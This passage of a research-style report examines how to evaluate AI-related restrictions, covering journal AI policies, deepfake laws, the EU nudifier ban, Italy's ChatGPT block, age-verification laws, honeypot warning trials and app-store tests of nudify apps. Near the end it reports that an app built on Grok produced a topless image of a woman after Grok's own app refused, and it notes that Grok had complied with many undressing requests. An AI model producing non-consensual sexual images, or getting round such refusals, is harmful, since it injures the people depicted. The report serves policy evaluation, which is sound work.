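which rearranges to β = (q − h) / (m − h). Nobody knows m, but it cannot exceed 1, so β is at least (q − h) / (1 − h). For "these" this is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%.

Kobak and colleagues searched more than 15 million abstracts and estimated that at least 13.5% of those from 2024 were AI-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues instead count papers that contain any of a large set of words that AI models overuse. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of these words, so the lower bound comes close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers were AI-assisted in December 2025.

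The projected frequency is a counterfactual for a world without chatbots. An evaluator of a journal's AI policy needs to know how much AI-assisted writing there would have been with chatbots but without the policy. Word counts can show only the observed share of papers with AI-assisted writing, so the counterfactual has to come from another source, such as journals with no policy.

The method also becomes less reliable as people's habits change. Authors who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its vocabulary, which makes AI use look higher than it is. Others avoid words that have become known as signs of AI writing, and according to Lee, "delve" declined once people had discussed it widely. New models also overuse different words. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that in abstracts from the publisher MDPI, "crucial" fell from 9.9% in 2024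 to 7.9% in 2025 while "enhance" rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. Anyone who tracked only "crucial" would have concluded that AI writing was declining, but in the same year Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for biomedical abstracts rose from 31% to 53%.

Lee ran a placebo test on Korean abstracts from before ChatGPT, when the true share was practically zero. Single words still produced an excess of 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points, so a policy effect of a point or two would be indistinguishable from noise. The choice of method changes the estimate far more. For Korean abstracts from 2026, Lee obtained a lower bound of 16% from single words, a lower bound of 33% from a set of words, and an estimate of 72% with Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator.

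A difference-in-differences between journals removes much of this trouble, since habits that change equally in both groups largely cancel, but it does not remove changes in habits caused by the policy itself. Suppose 40% of papers involve AI at journals with and without a ban, and a marker word appears in 10% of human papers and 50% of AI-assisted ones. The marker's excess over the human rate is 16 points in both groups. If authors at the journals with a ban then edit out half of the telltale words, so that the marker appears in only 25% of their AI-assisted papers, the excess there drops to 6 points. The ban seems to have cut AI use by more than half, although authors use AI as much as before and only hide it better.

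### Journal AI policies

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy. He and Bu estimated AI-assisted writing from the mix of adjectives in abstracts. It rose steeply from 2023 in journals with and without a policy, and the growth rates did not differ significantly.

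This finding provides almost no evidence about bans. He and Bu pooled all journals with a policy, of which 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and only 27 prohibited it, among them the *Annals of Mathematics*. Nearly all the disclosure policies (96.8%) explicitly permit AI help with writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect less AI text in those journals, and a fair test of a disclosure rule would measure whether authors disclose.

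He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when they estimate there were still about 40 AI-assisted papers for each disclosure. Two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of journals had one. That is roughly what we would expect if the policies made no difference to disclosure, although journals differ in size, so those with a policy may not publish 70% of papers. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they would have missed any in cover letters or submission forms, where a few journals ask for them.

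Some authors who didn't disclose AI use may have had a legitimate reason. Bradford, writing in *The Scientist*, quotes a critic, Glynn, who wants publishers to end ambiguities such as the exemption for "light editing". An author who used a chatbot to fix grammar might reasonably think the rule didn't apply. The method He and Bu used cannot distinguish polishing from wholesale generation, so nobody knows how many of the undisclosed cases broke a rule.

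He and Bu recorded the journals' policies in January 2025 and did not know when each journal had adopted its own, so their study is not a difference-in-differences. It treats a journal that introduced a policy in December 2024 as already having one in 2023, which dilutes any effect. By October 2025 nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. He and Bu warn that recent policies may not yet have had time to work, because papers take months to publish.

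The finding of "no significant difference" is also weaker than it sounds. Average monthly growth, in logarithms, was 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without (p = 0.72). Over 29 months, those rates compound to rises of 3.4-fold and 5.5-fold, if the logarithms are natural. A policy that slowed growth that much would be a considerable success. But an average of monthly log changes depends only on the first and last months, and the share in early 2023 was so small that a slight error in it would distort the result. The test statistic implies that the test used only about 30 monthly figures per group, despite the millions of papers. In one subgroup, growth averaged 0.077 with a policy and −0.020 without, and even that difference was not significant. The better evidence against a large effect is He and Bu's graph, in which the two groups rise almost together.

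### Art platforms that took opposite sides

In February 2023 the Chinese art platform Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated artwork, and in March another Chinese art platform, Lofter, launched its own AI image generator. In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Huang, Fu and Ghose studied how artists responded. Each decision applied to everyone on the platform at once, which left no unaffected artists to serve as a comparison group, so the researchers compared artists with others who had joined a few months earlier, matching them by time since joining. For example, an artist in her twelfth month when the ban arrived could be compared with people whose twelfth month came before it.

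Artists posted less on Lofter after the launch of its generator and more on Graffiti Kingdom after the ban. Measured as the logarithm of monthly uploads plus one, activity fell by about 0.09 at Lofter in the first month and rose by about 0.02 at Graffiti Kingdom. Lofter withdrew the generator within days, but the decline lasted at least six months, which supports the researchers' view that artists were reacting to the platform's apparent attitude toward them as well as to the tool.

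The study measures all uploads, so it doesn't show how many AI images the ban prevented. The result still matters for estimating AI images as a share of content. If a ban encourages people to post more of their own work, that share falls even when the number of AI images stays the same.

### Deepfake laws in eight democracies

For sexual deepfakes, the closest thing to a comparison of countries is *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a preliminary study by Shultz published by the European Digital Media Observatory. Shultz used a custom search engine to look for the names of about 2,200 members of parliament from eight democracies on some two dozen websites that host deepfakes, and found dozens of the names. Women were far more likely to appear than men, and legislators in countries with explicit laws against such content were "meaningfully less likely" to appear than those elsewhere. Shultz interprets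 the difference between countries as a mild deterrent effect and plans to publish the full results at the end of 2026.

The outcome is whether a politician's name appears on those sites, so it measures the number of people affected rather than the number of images or views. It misses private individuals, private groups and any site outside the two dozen. Searching for names can also pick up pages that contain no deepfake and miss deepfakes posted without a name.

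The comparison cannot establish deterrence, though it is a reasonable guess. Laws vary only between countries, so the study has eight observations on this question, not 2,200. If four of the countries had explicit laws, a perfect split between the two groups would still arise by chance one time in 70. Countries also differ in how famous their politicians are abroad and in which languages the sites' users speak. An American who posts a fake of another country's minister has little to fear from that country's law. If countries tend to pass laws after a scandal involving their own politicians, the comparison could also hide a real effect.

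Shultz could turn this into a difference-in-differences by running the same search every few months. Germany has drafted a law that would create new offences for sexual deepfakes, so Shultz could compare the before-and-after change for its legislators with the change for legislators in countries whose law stays the same. The search should record when each name first appears, because old deepfakes can stay online for years after a law stops people from making new ones.

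### Evaluating the EU ban on nudifiers

The EU ban has applied in every member state since 2 December 2026, so no member state without the ban is available for comparison. To estimate what would have happened without it, evaluators will have to use countries outside the EU, services the ban doesn't cover, or differences within the EU in how much the ban changed.

The obvious first step is to compare the EU with other countries. The EU is effectively a single restricted unit, since all 27 states came under the ban on the same day and a nudifier's operator may well treat them as one market. The comparison countries also have their own laws. Britain, for example, has moved to criminalise making and sharing sexual deepfakes, so comparing the EU with Britain would measure the ban's effect relative to British law rather than no law.

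The ban may also affect the comparison countries. Some EU users will keep visiting through virtual private networks, which make them appear to be in another country. Like displacement to a comparison service, this makes the estimated cut too large. If operators close their sites worldwide because of the ban, visits also fall in the comparison countries, so the estimated cut is too small and might even be zero.

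Other changes in the EU may coincide with the ban, and a comparison with services the ban does not cover can help account for them. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) estimated how Google's AI search results affected Reddit by comparing 70,683 ordinary subreddits with 34,329 adult ones. For the EU, a similar comparison could use photo-editing apps that cannot undress people. The table below uses invented numbers, with visits before the ban set to 100.

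| Services | Change in the EU | Change elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudifiers | −30 | +10 | −40 |
| Photo editors that cannot undress people | −5 | +5 | −10 |
| Triple difference | | | −30 |

Estimated visits to the editors also fell by 10 points in the EU relative to elsewhere, perhaps because the company that estimates visits changed its method there. Subtracting this fall leaves an effect of −30 points for the ban. This method, called a triple difference, assumes that whatever affected the editors would have affected the nudifiers equally. It doesn't correct for virtual private networks or worldwide closures. It also requires editors that blocked users would not switch to, which rules out any general image generator with a weak filter.

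The EU ban changed the law more in some member states than in others. As Shultz notes, the 27 states have 27 different sets of rules on deepfake pornography, so an evaluator could compare the change in use between states that had weak laws and states that had strict ones. This estimates only the difference between the ban's effects in the two groups. If the ban cut use by 25% in the first group and 10% in the second, the comparison gives 15 percentage points. If it cut use by 25% in both, the comparison gives zero, and a careless reader would conclude that the ban had failed.

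Enforcement dates may provide better comparisons than the date of the ban. Most of the leading nudifier sites were still open when the ban began, so much of the effect will depend on when regulators act against each site. An evaluator could compare sites that regulators have acted against with sites they haven't reached yet, much as Ma and colleagues did with communities that had not yet adopted a ban. Users will move between sites, so the evaluator would also need the total across all of them.

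Regulators will probably start with the largest or fastest-growing sites, which brings back the selection problem. They could avoid it for the smaller sites by acting against them in random order. Deliberately delaying action against an abusive site would be hard to defend, but no regulator has the staff to pursue every site at once, and a random order need not be slower than any other.

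## Search volume and web traffic

Outside evaluators of the EU ban will need to estimate how many people use nudifiers, because the operators have little reason to share their records. Search and web traffic data cover most countries and go back years. Google Trends shows how often people search for a term, and firms such as Similarweb estimate visits to websites, but neither source counts the images people make.

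### What the data measure

Google Trends does not give the number of searches. Google takes a sample of searches, calculates the share that were for a given term in a given place and week, and rescales the shares so that the highest one in the chosen period becomes 100:

index = 100 × share this week / highest weekly share in the period

Suppose 20 of every million searches in a country are for nudifiers in January and 40 in February. An index that sets the peak month to 100 gives 50 for January and 100 for February. In March a school scandal fills the news, and the share jumps to 200 per million. Anyone who downloads the series in April will see 10 for January, 20 for February and 100 for March, although the earlier searches haven't changed. If the evaluator downloads each country separately, a value of 100 in both Malta and Germany means only that each was at its own peak.

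Rescaling preserves ratios. If the index is 30 in a week when the synthetic control gives 60, the term's share of searches was half what it would otherwise have been, whatever peak the index is scaled to. Evaluators should therefore report effects as percentages of the counterfactual, because a fall of 30 points means little by itself. Sampling is a harder problem because it makes the index unreliable for rare terms, which may well include the name of a nudifier in a small country.

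Traffic firms usually cannot see a website's own logs, so they estimate its visits and unique visitors from other data. Someone who opens a site on five days in a month makes five visits but counts as one visitor. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which used Similarweb to study nudifiers, advises readers to treat such figures as signs of scale and proportion, not precise counts.

Researchers can estimate a counterfactual from search volume or web traffic with a synthetic control or a difference-in-differences, using countries or states without the restriction for comparison. Both kinds of data usually cover many such places, and they often include the weeks before a rule even if no one was collecting data for a study then.

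### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On Friday 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, which began the next day and lasted until late April. The authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data, not to what people made with the chatbot. But the block began suddenly on a clear date, so it is a good test of how people respond when a government cuts off an AI service.

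Within three weeks of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky had compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France, using their public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

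"Output" here means releases, finished versions of a program that others can install. On a typical day about 2.4% of developers published one, and the estimated effect was a fall of 1.2 percentage points, or about half. Given the standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for developers who listed no employer or other organisation.

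Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that output recovered because people had found ways around the block. They used other EU countries to build synthetic controls for daily Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) and for use of Tor, free software that hides where a user is connecting from. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Italy's index for VPN searches was 52 points above its counterfactual. If that Monday was Italy's peak, which the index sets at 100, the counterfactual was about 48 and searches had roughly doubled. The gap shrank over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the working week.

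The number of Italians using Tor's standard entry points hardly changed, but use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by almost 10%. This supports the idea that people were trying to reach a service that would otherwise block them.

VPN searches track new users rather than everyone still getting round the block. Someone who installs a VPN on Monday has no reason to search for it on Thursday, so the quick fall in searches does not mean that people stopped using VPNs. Some of Monday's searches may also have come from people who had just read about VPNs in the news. Nobody measured how much Italians used ChatGPT during the block, so the study can't show what share of use the block stopped. Developers could also have switched to AI tools that remained available, such as Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, without searching for a VPN.

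In 2024 the same economists replaced the paper with a new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison countries and no longer used releases as a main outcome. They found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced developers, who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to record some output on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing these developers down. Experienced developers resolved slightly fewer reported problems but were otherwise largely unaffected.

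The 50% fall is therefore not a reliable estimate of the block's effect. The estimates for VPN searches and Tor are the same in both versions, though the 2024 paper puts them in an appendix and calls them "tentative evidence" that users adapted quickly.

### US age-verification laws

The most developed study based on search data concerns ordinary pornography. Since January 2023 many US states have required adult websites to verify visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, verified ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly every other state that passed such a law. XVideos, its largest competitor, ignored the laws.

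Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, estimated how searches changed in the three months after a law. The table combines their percentages with the index points from the preprint, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*

| Search term | Average change in index points | Change relative to the counterfactual |
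|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −33.8 | −51% |
| XVideos | +27.9 | +48.1% |
| VPN | +13.3 | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +3.5 | +4.3% |

They used a generalised synthetic control, which can handle many restricted states with different starting dates. From the states without a law, it estimates a few patterns that states share over time, such as a national trend. It then works out from each restricted state's past how strongly that state followed each pattern:

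counterfactual in week t = λ₁ × f₁(t) + λ₂ × f₂(t) + …

Each f is the value of a shared pattern in that week, and each λ is how strongly the state follows that pattern. This method drops the limits on an ordinary synthetic control's weights. To reduce the risk of matching the past by accident, it uses the number of patterns that best predicts weeks left out of the fitting.

*Generalized synthetic control*, part of the documentation for the statistics package mlsynth, describes an independent re-run that came within 0.15 points of three of the four estimates. For Pornhub, the re-run gave −33.1 instead of −33.8, because the published figure does not correspond to the number of patterns this procedure selects. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

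### Testing 3,200 versions of the analysis

Researchers who make many small analytic decisions can end up, even in good faith, with the version that suits them. To guard against this, Lang and colleagues registered their main design in advance and then ran a multiverse analysis, which repeats the estimate under many other reasonable choices. They started the data in 2019 or 2022, dated each law from its passage or from the day it took effect, looked one or three months ahead, grouped states by type of age check, and used two kinds of synthetic control. This produced 800 estimates for each search term.

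The direction of the effect matched the prediction in 98% of the estimates for Pornhub, 98.6% for XVideos, 80.9% for VPNs and 100% for "porn". Every exception came from an estimate that dated the law from its passage. This is reassuring because websites often changed nothing until months later, so an analysis that starts at passage averages in weeks with no effect.

The 3,200 estimates are not independent of one another, because they all use the same index and assume that the laws did not affect searches in other states. If the index misrepresents how people behave after a block, every estimate will share the error. The researchers also dropped a planned placebo test on the states without a law because it involved too many combinations.

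### From searches to visits

Lang and colleagues checked whether searches reflect visits by comparing worldwide Google Trends figures with Similarweb's traffic estimates for 2020 to 2025. The correlation was 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos. Squaring these correlations shows that searches account for about 71% and 66% of the variation in estimated visits.

This is good evidence that searches and visits usually move together. But it does not show that a 51% fall in searches means a 51% fall in visits, especially in a state where a law has just changed how people reach the site. Lang and colleagues mention that sites that complied reported losing at least 80% of their traffic. Searches could also exaggerate the loss, because Google locates them by internet address. Suppose people in a state make 100 searches a week for a site before it blocks them. Afterwards, 50 searches still appear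 there, 30 continue through VPN servers in other states and 20 stop. Google Trends would show a 50% fall, when the real fall is 20%.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) raise this objection in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* and add that the index shows the direction of a shift between sites better than the size of that shift.

### Why the percentages do not add up

It is tempting to set the 48% gain at XVideos against the 51% loss at Pornhub and conclude that the laws reduced searches by only 3%. But the two percentages have different bases. Before the laws, people searched for Pornhub about three times as often as for XVideos. If the counterfactual is 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos, the figures become:

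| Site | Counterfactual searches | Searches with the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 300 | 147 | −153 |
| XVideos | 100 | 148 | +48 |
| Both | 400 | 295 | −105 |

Combined searches for the two sites fall by 26%. The net reduction of 105 is about two-thirds of the 153 that Pornhub lost, which agrees with Lang and colleagues' calculation.

This sum can't include the 23.6% rise in VPN searches, because one search may lead to hundreds of visits or to none. The two sites also receive only about 40% of the traffic to adult websites, so the sum misses anyone who moved to a third site. Brown and colleagues used individual people's browsing records and estimated that time spent on adult sites had a net fall of only about 10%.

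The form of the restriction may affect how many people try to get round it. In Louisiana, where adults could prove their age without giving Pornhub their identity, VPN searches rose by only about 5 points in the preprint's separate analysis, which was not statistically significant. Across all the states that adopted a law, most of which Pornhub blocked completely, the average rise was 13 points. One state is too few to show whether the form of the restriction explains the difference. The rise elsewhere was not a brief reaction to the news, since the Phoenix Center (2025) found that VPN searches stayed high for about 20 weeks.

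### Traffic to nudifiers

Nobody appears to have published a similar study of searches for nudifiers, but traffic totals seem to show rapid growth. In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis reported in Indicator that 85 nudifier sites drew about 18.5 million visitors a month. In August 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported that 181 sites drew 40.1 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. It also cited a 2023 investigation by the research firm Graphika, which counted 24 million visitors in one month.

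| Count | Sites | Visitors a month | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, 2023 | 34 | 24 million | about 706,000 |
| Lakatos, 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million | about 218,000 |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million | about 222,000 |

Between 2025 and 2026 total traffic more than doubled, but so did the number of sites, and the average per site stayed at about 220,000. A longer list produces a higher total even if nobody's behaviour has changed. But the steady average doesn't prove that traffic was flat. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had no traffic data for 21 of its sites, and the average for the other 160 is about 251,000. Longer lists also tend to add smaller sites, which lower the average. Graphika's average is three times as high, probably because its list was shorter rather than because interest has collapsed since 2023.

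The lists also differ in what they include. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted face-swapping, video and clothes-changing tools if they could produce sexual images of real people, even when their makers advertised them for something else. The ten most popular sites on its list drew 161 million visits from December to February, about 54 million a month. Indicator (2025) estimated that its own group of ten leading nudifiers drew just over 10 million visits in October 2025. Two months of traffic growth surely can't explain a fivefold difference.

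Following the same sites over time avoids this problem, but the 4% rise in six months at Indicator's ten sites obscures large changes at individual sites. One well-known nudifier had 1.98 million visits in October, more than double its monthly average for December to May. If it was one of the ten, it gained about a million visits while the group gained only about 400,000, so the other nine probably lost about 600,000 combined. A fixed list also misses new sites. A better series would apply the same entry rule every month, such as including every nudifier with more than 50,000 visits, and report how much of the total came from new sites.

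### What direct traffic hides

According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 52.4% of visits to its top ten sites were direct, meaning the visitor typed the address, used a bookmark or otherwise arrived without a recorded source. Unpaid search results brought 25%, links on other websites 16.1%, social media 3.6% and display advertising 2.7%.

Google Trends therefore misses much of the demand for nudifiers, and it may even move in the opposite direction from visits. Suppose a public campaign halves the number of people who search for nudifiers, while people who have bookmarked the sites keep visiting. The search index falls by 50%, but visits fall by only about 12.5%. If a regulator instead blocks the sites' addresses, regular users who never needed to search start looking for the new addresses, so the index rises while visits fall.

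The source of a visit is also weak evidence of how the person first found the site. A teenager who taps an advertisement once and then bookmarks the page might produce one visit from advertising and thirty direct ones. Removing every advertisement might therefore prevent many more visits than the 4.4 million (2.7% of 161 million) that came from advertising, though the effect would appear slowly, as old users left and were not replaced.

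Country figures would be more useful for evaluating national laws. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue attributes 3.1 million of the 161 million visits to the United Kingdom, where creating a sexual deepfake of an adult, or asking someone else to, became an offence on 6 February 2026. That date falls within the three months it studied, but it published only the three-month total. With monthly figures, an evaluator could compare the change in UK visits with the change in countries without a new law. VPN use would make the estimated cut in visits too large, as with the EU ban.

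### After the blocks on Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*), and Malaysia followed the next day. On 19 January, eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) reported that people in both countries could still reach it through a VPN or by changing a network setting. No published study appears to have measured how searches or visits changed in either country.

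Kreitmeir and Raschky's design for Italy would work here, with neighbouring countries that left Grok open as the donors. X introduced its own paywall and technical limits within days of the blocks, and the donors would account for these changes if users everywhere responded to them similarly. Separating these events would require daily data. Even dating both blocks to Monday 12 January, when many news reports appeared, would wrongly count the first weekend as before the blocks.

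Worldwide traffic figures are of limited help. PPC Land's *ChatGPT's lead shrinks as Gemini surges in AI traffic war* gives Similarweb estimates in which Grok's share of visits to chatbot websites rose from 2.4% in October 2025 to 3.5% in January 2026, the month of the restrictions. Some people may have moved from the X account to Grok's own website, but the share was already climbing before January, and the scandal also publicized Grok. The estimates leave out assistants built into other services, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*, so they would omit use of the X account, and anyone who switched from it to the website would look like a new user.

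Requests on X are a more direct measure of demand. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for posts that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance and found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most were posted in the two weeks up to 11 January. Users still posted over 33,000 in February and over 15,000 in March, when Grok appeared to have largely stopped complying. A count of requests includes refused ones, which a count of images would miss, but like a filter's log of refusals, it leaves out people who no longer ask.

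### When nudifier sites close

Nudifiers had faced lawsuits, new laws and action by platforms for two years before Lakatos's investigation. Some had closed, but Lakatos found that the industry as a whole had adapted. That conclusion is plausible, but no one has published a comparison of visits before and after a particular lawsuit or block.

Such a comparison should group sites by operator. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked closely at 28 sites and identified at least 12 groups of domains that seemed to share an operator. It suspects that operators keep spare domains in case they lose one. If a closed site's visitors move to another domain run by the same business, a count by domain would record the move as a successful closure and the growth of a rival.

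## Decoys and test accounts

Traffic figures show how many people reach a nudifier, but not how many would have turned back at a warning or what the tool would have made for them. To find out, researchers can use decoys and test accounts. A honeypot is a decoy service that records what people do when they come looking for prohibited content, so it measures demand and deterrence. A test account is a fake user's account on a real service, which researchers use to check what the service will show, make or remove, so it measures availability. Demand and availability can change separately. If an app store removed every nudifier, researchers using test accounts would find none there, but just as many people might still click on an advertisement for one.

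### Warnings on a decoy website

Jeremy Prichard, an Australian criminologist, and colleagues have run randomised honeypot trials since 2017. They built a working bodybuilding website, advertised it on social media to young Australian men, and placed fake advertisements among its articles. One advertised a pornography site whose adult performers looked younger than they were, as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. Software randomly sent each man who clicked either straight to the fake site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first. The researchers recorded whether he then tried to enter, and anyone who did saw a message that the site was down for maintenance.

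CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database of crime-prevention programmes, describes two of the trials. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) reported another in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*.

| Trial | Decoy | Tried to enter, no warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019, 419 participants | Lawful pornography | 73% | 48% to 62%, depending on the message |
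| 2019–2020 | Free pornography in return for sexual images of a woman | 60% | 43% (text-only message) |
| Published 2024, 474 participants | Lawful pornography | About 75% | 35% to 47%, depending on the message |

Warnings were assigned at random, so the men who saw none provide the counterfactual for those who did. In the image-sharing trial, the rate was 60% in the control group and 43% among men who saw the text message, a fall of 17 percentage points. With 102 men in the control group and 177 in the text message group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to one of about 29.

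The trials don't show how much of the effect came from the banner's wording, because the control group saw no banner and any full-screen interruption might make some people give up. In the earliest trial, the messages that mentioned police tracing or possible illegality worked best, which suggests that the content matters. With the weakest message, 62% still tried to enter, compared with 73% of the control group, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding a group that saw a neutral banner would settle the question.

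The two trials that used the same decoy may not be independent. Each had a control group of 100, and the odds ratios that Prichard and colleagues report imply that 73% of the later control group tried to enter, the same percentage as in the earlier one. If both trials used the same 100 men as controls, and those men were unusually eager to enter, both trials would have overstated the effect.

Nobody observed where the men who turned back went, so the trials show how many the warning kept out of the decoy site but not its net effect. The participants were also opportunists, since they had come to read about bodybuilding, and they should be easier to deter than regular users.

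A honeypot is a poor measure of how many people want something, because the number of visitors depends on the advertising. If the researchers had doubled their advertising budget, they would probably have recruited the 419 men in about half the time, even with the same demand. The count is informative only if the advertising stays the same, for example when comparing two countries before and after one of them passes a law.

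None of these three trials tested an AI image tool. The image-sharing decoy comes closest because its visitors would have had to supply a picture of a woman, but people who use nudifiers often have a particular victim in mind and may be more determined than those visitors. Researchers could adapt the design fairly easily by advertising a fake nudifier, randomly showing some visitors a warning that sexual deepfakes are illegal, and counting how many press the button to upload a photo. To also measure displacement, they would need participants who had agreed to share their browsing records, and people may behave better than usual when they know someone is watching.

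### What test accounts found in the app stores

Apple and Google prohibit nudifiers in their app stores, and several groups checked in 2026 whether the stores enforced the rule. In January the Tech Transparency Project found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Each company removed more than two dozen after the group and CNBC contacted it.

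*Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published by the Tech Transparency Project in April, describes tests of both companies' app stores. Testers created new accounts, typed seven search terms into each store and tried the first ten apps that came up for each term, using AI-generated photos of invented women. Of 46 apps in Apple's store, 18 could undress the woman or show her scantily clad, as could 20 of 49 on Google Play. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

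In March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found certain nudifiers using search terms that no longer brought them up in June. It took the change as a sign that both companies had acted.

For its October test, the Tech Transparency Project set up two accounts for a 13-year-old in each store and switched on parental controls for one of each pair. It tried 14 search terms and tested the first 15 apps for each. Both stores blocked four of the most explicit terms, and Apple blocked a fifth. The terms that still worked, mostly ordinary phrases for editing photos or making videos, led to the 135 apps even with parental controls on.

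The searches differed each time, so the totals of 102 apps in January, 38 in April and 135 in October don't show a trend. The kind of app seems to have changed too. The January apps averaged about 7 million downloads each (about 700 million in total), while the October apps averaged about 41 million (5.5 billion in total). The October list must include some very popular general-purpose editors, and most people who downloaded those surely never used them to undress anyone.

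### Why a clean search can mislead

The June and October results can both be right, although they seem to conflict. A search may return no nudifiers because the store deleted the apps, the developers renamed them, or the store stopped showing results for that search. Google told the Tech Transparency Project in October that it had suspended apps and restricted related search terms.

Suppose an app store holds 200 nudifier apps, and explicit search terms bring up 40 of them. The store blocks those terms and deletes 10 apps. Anyone who repeats the original searches finds none, an apparent fall of 100%, but 190 apps remain, so the real fall is 5%. Blocking the terms may still do some good, because a curious teenager might give up after one failed search, but repeating the searches doesn't measure how often that happens.

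Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, collected all 420 apps returned by a search for one everyday phrase, with no explicit terms. They were able to test 155 that let a user put any face on any body. In each app, they tried to put the face of a clothed, AI-generated person on an AI-generated nude body, using four pairs of images: a man and a woman with light skin, and a man and a woman with dark skin. All four attempts worked in 109 apps, only some worked in 16, and 30 apps blocked every attempt. None of the 155 store listings described the app as a nudifier, so a test limited to apps advertised that way would have missed all 109.

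Small choices in such a test change the result. Of the 16 inconsistent apps, 12 refused the light-skinned woman but accepted at least one of the other three. A tester with only that one pair of images would have recorded those 12 as safe. Whether the tester pays matters even more. Of the 109 apps that always complied, 61 charged for face swapping, so a tester who never paid would have had no result for those 61. The Tech Transparency Project used only free features in April, although it also counted some apps whose paid templates plainly showed what they did.

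Testing an app is also different from testing the model behind it. In the April test, Grok's own app refused to undress the woman in the photo, but another app that used Grok to make its images produced a picture of her topless. The second app's developer said he had not known that Grok could do this, and tightened the settings. An evaluator who had tested only the Grok app would have concluded that xAI's restriction worked, even though the model could still produce such images through another app.

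### Measuring the effect of Apple's new rule

Apple announced stricter guidelines three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the project's October findings. Moon (2026) reported them on 17 October in *Apple updates App Store rules to ensure it doesn't offer AI nudify apps*. According to Apple's developer news page, *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, apps must proactively prevent and remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. A separate guideline covers developers who show reviewers a harmless app and change it after approval. Apple says it always prohibited nudifiers and hidden features. The counterfactual for the new wording is therefore a store with a vaguer rule and the same reviewers, not a store without a rule.

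The face-swap test could serve as the baseline for an evaluation. Daffalla and colleagues found that 80% of the apps they tested in Apple's store always complied, against 59% on Google Play. They suggest this may be partly because Google already required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no such specific rule. If 60% of apps in Apple's store and 55% on Google Play always complied in a repeat test, the difference-in-differences would be about −16 percentage points. The EU ban on nudifiers, which began six weeks after Apple's change, applies to apps in both stores, so its effect might largely cancel out in this comparison.

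A repeat would need the original search and image pairs, and it would have to account for apps that disappear. Between the original search and the test, 43 apps disappeared from the stores, 27 of them from Google Play. If Google deleted those 27 because they were nudifiers, that would be a success for its enforcement, but its 59% share would describe only the remaining apps and look better than the share among all the apps the search found.

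Testers affect what they measure when they send their list to the company. Apple and Google deleted apps after the January and April reports, so a later test of the same apps shows how the companies respond to a journalist rather than how well they police their stores unprompted. Testers could measure both by reporting a randomly chosen half of the apps at once and the rest two weeks later. Removals in the unreported half during those two weeks would show what the company does on its own, and the extra removals in the reported half would show the effect of reporting. This would leave some nudifiers up for two more weeks, which is hard to justify for an app that produces images of children.

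Apps may be changed rather than deleted. In January, an app that children could download made a video of a clothed woman dancing topless, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. On the retest for the April report, it would not show her naked but did put her in a bikini. Two other apps had changed in the same way. An evaluator would record three successes if counting only nudity, but none if counting any sexualised edit.

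### Apps that hide their real function

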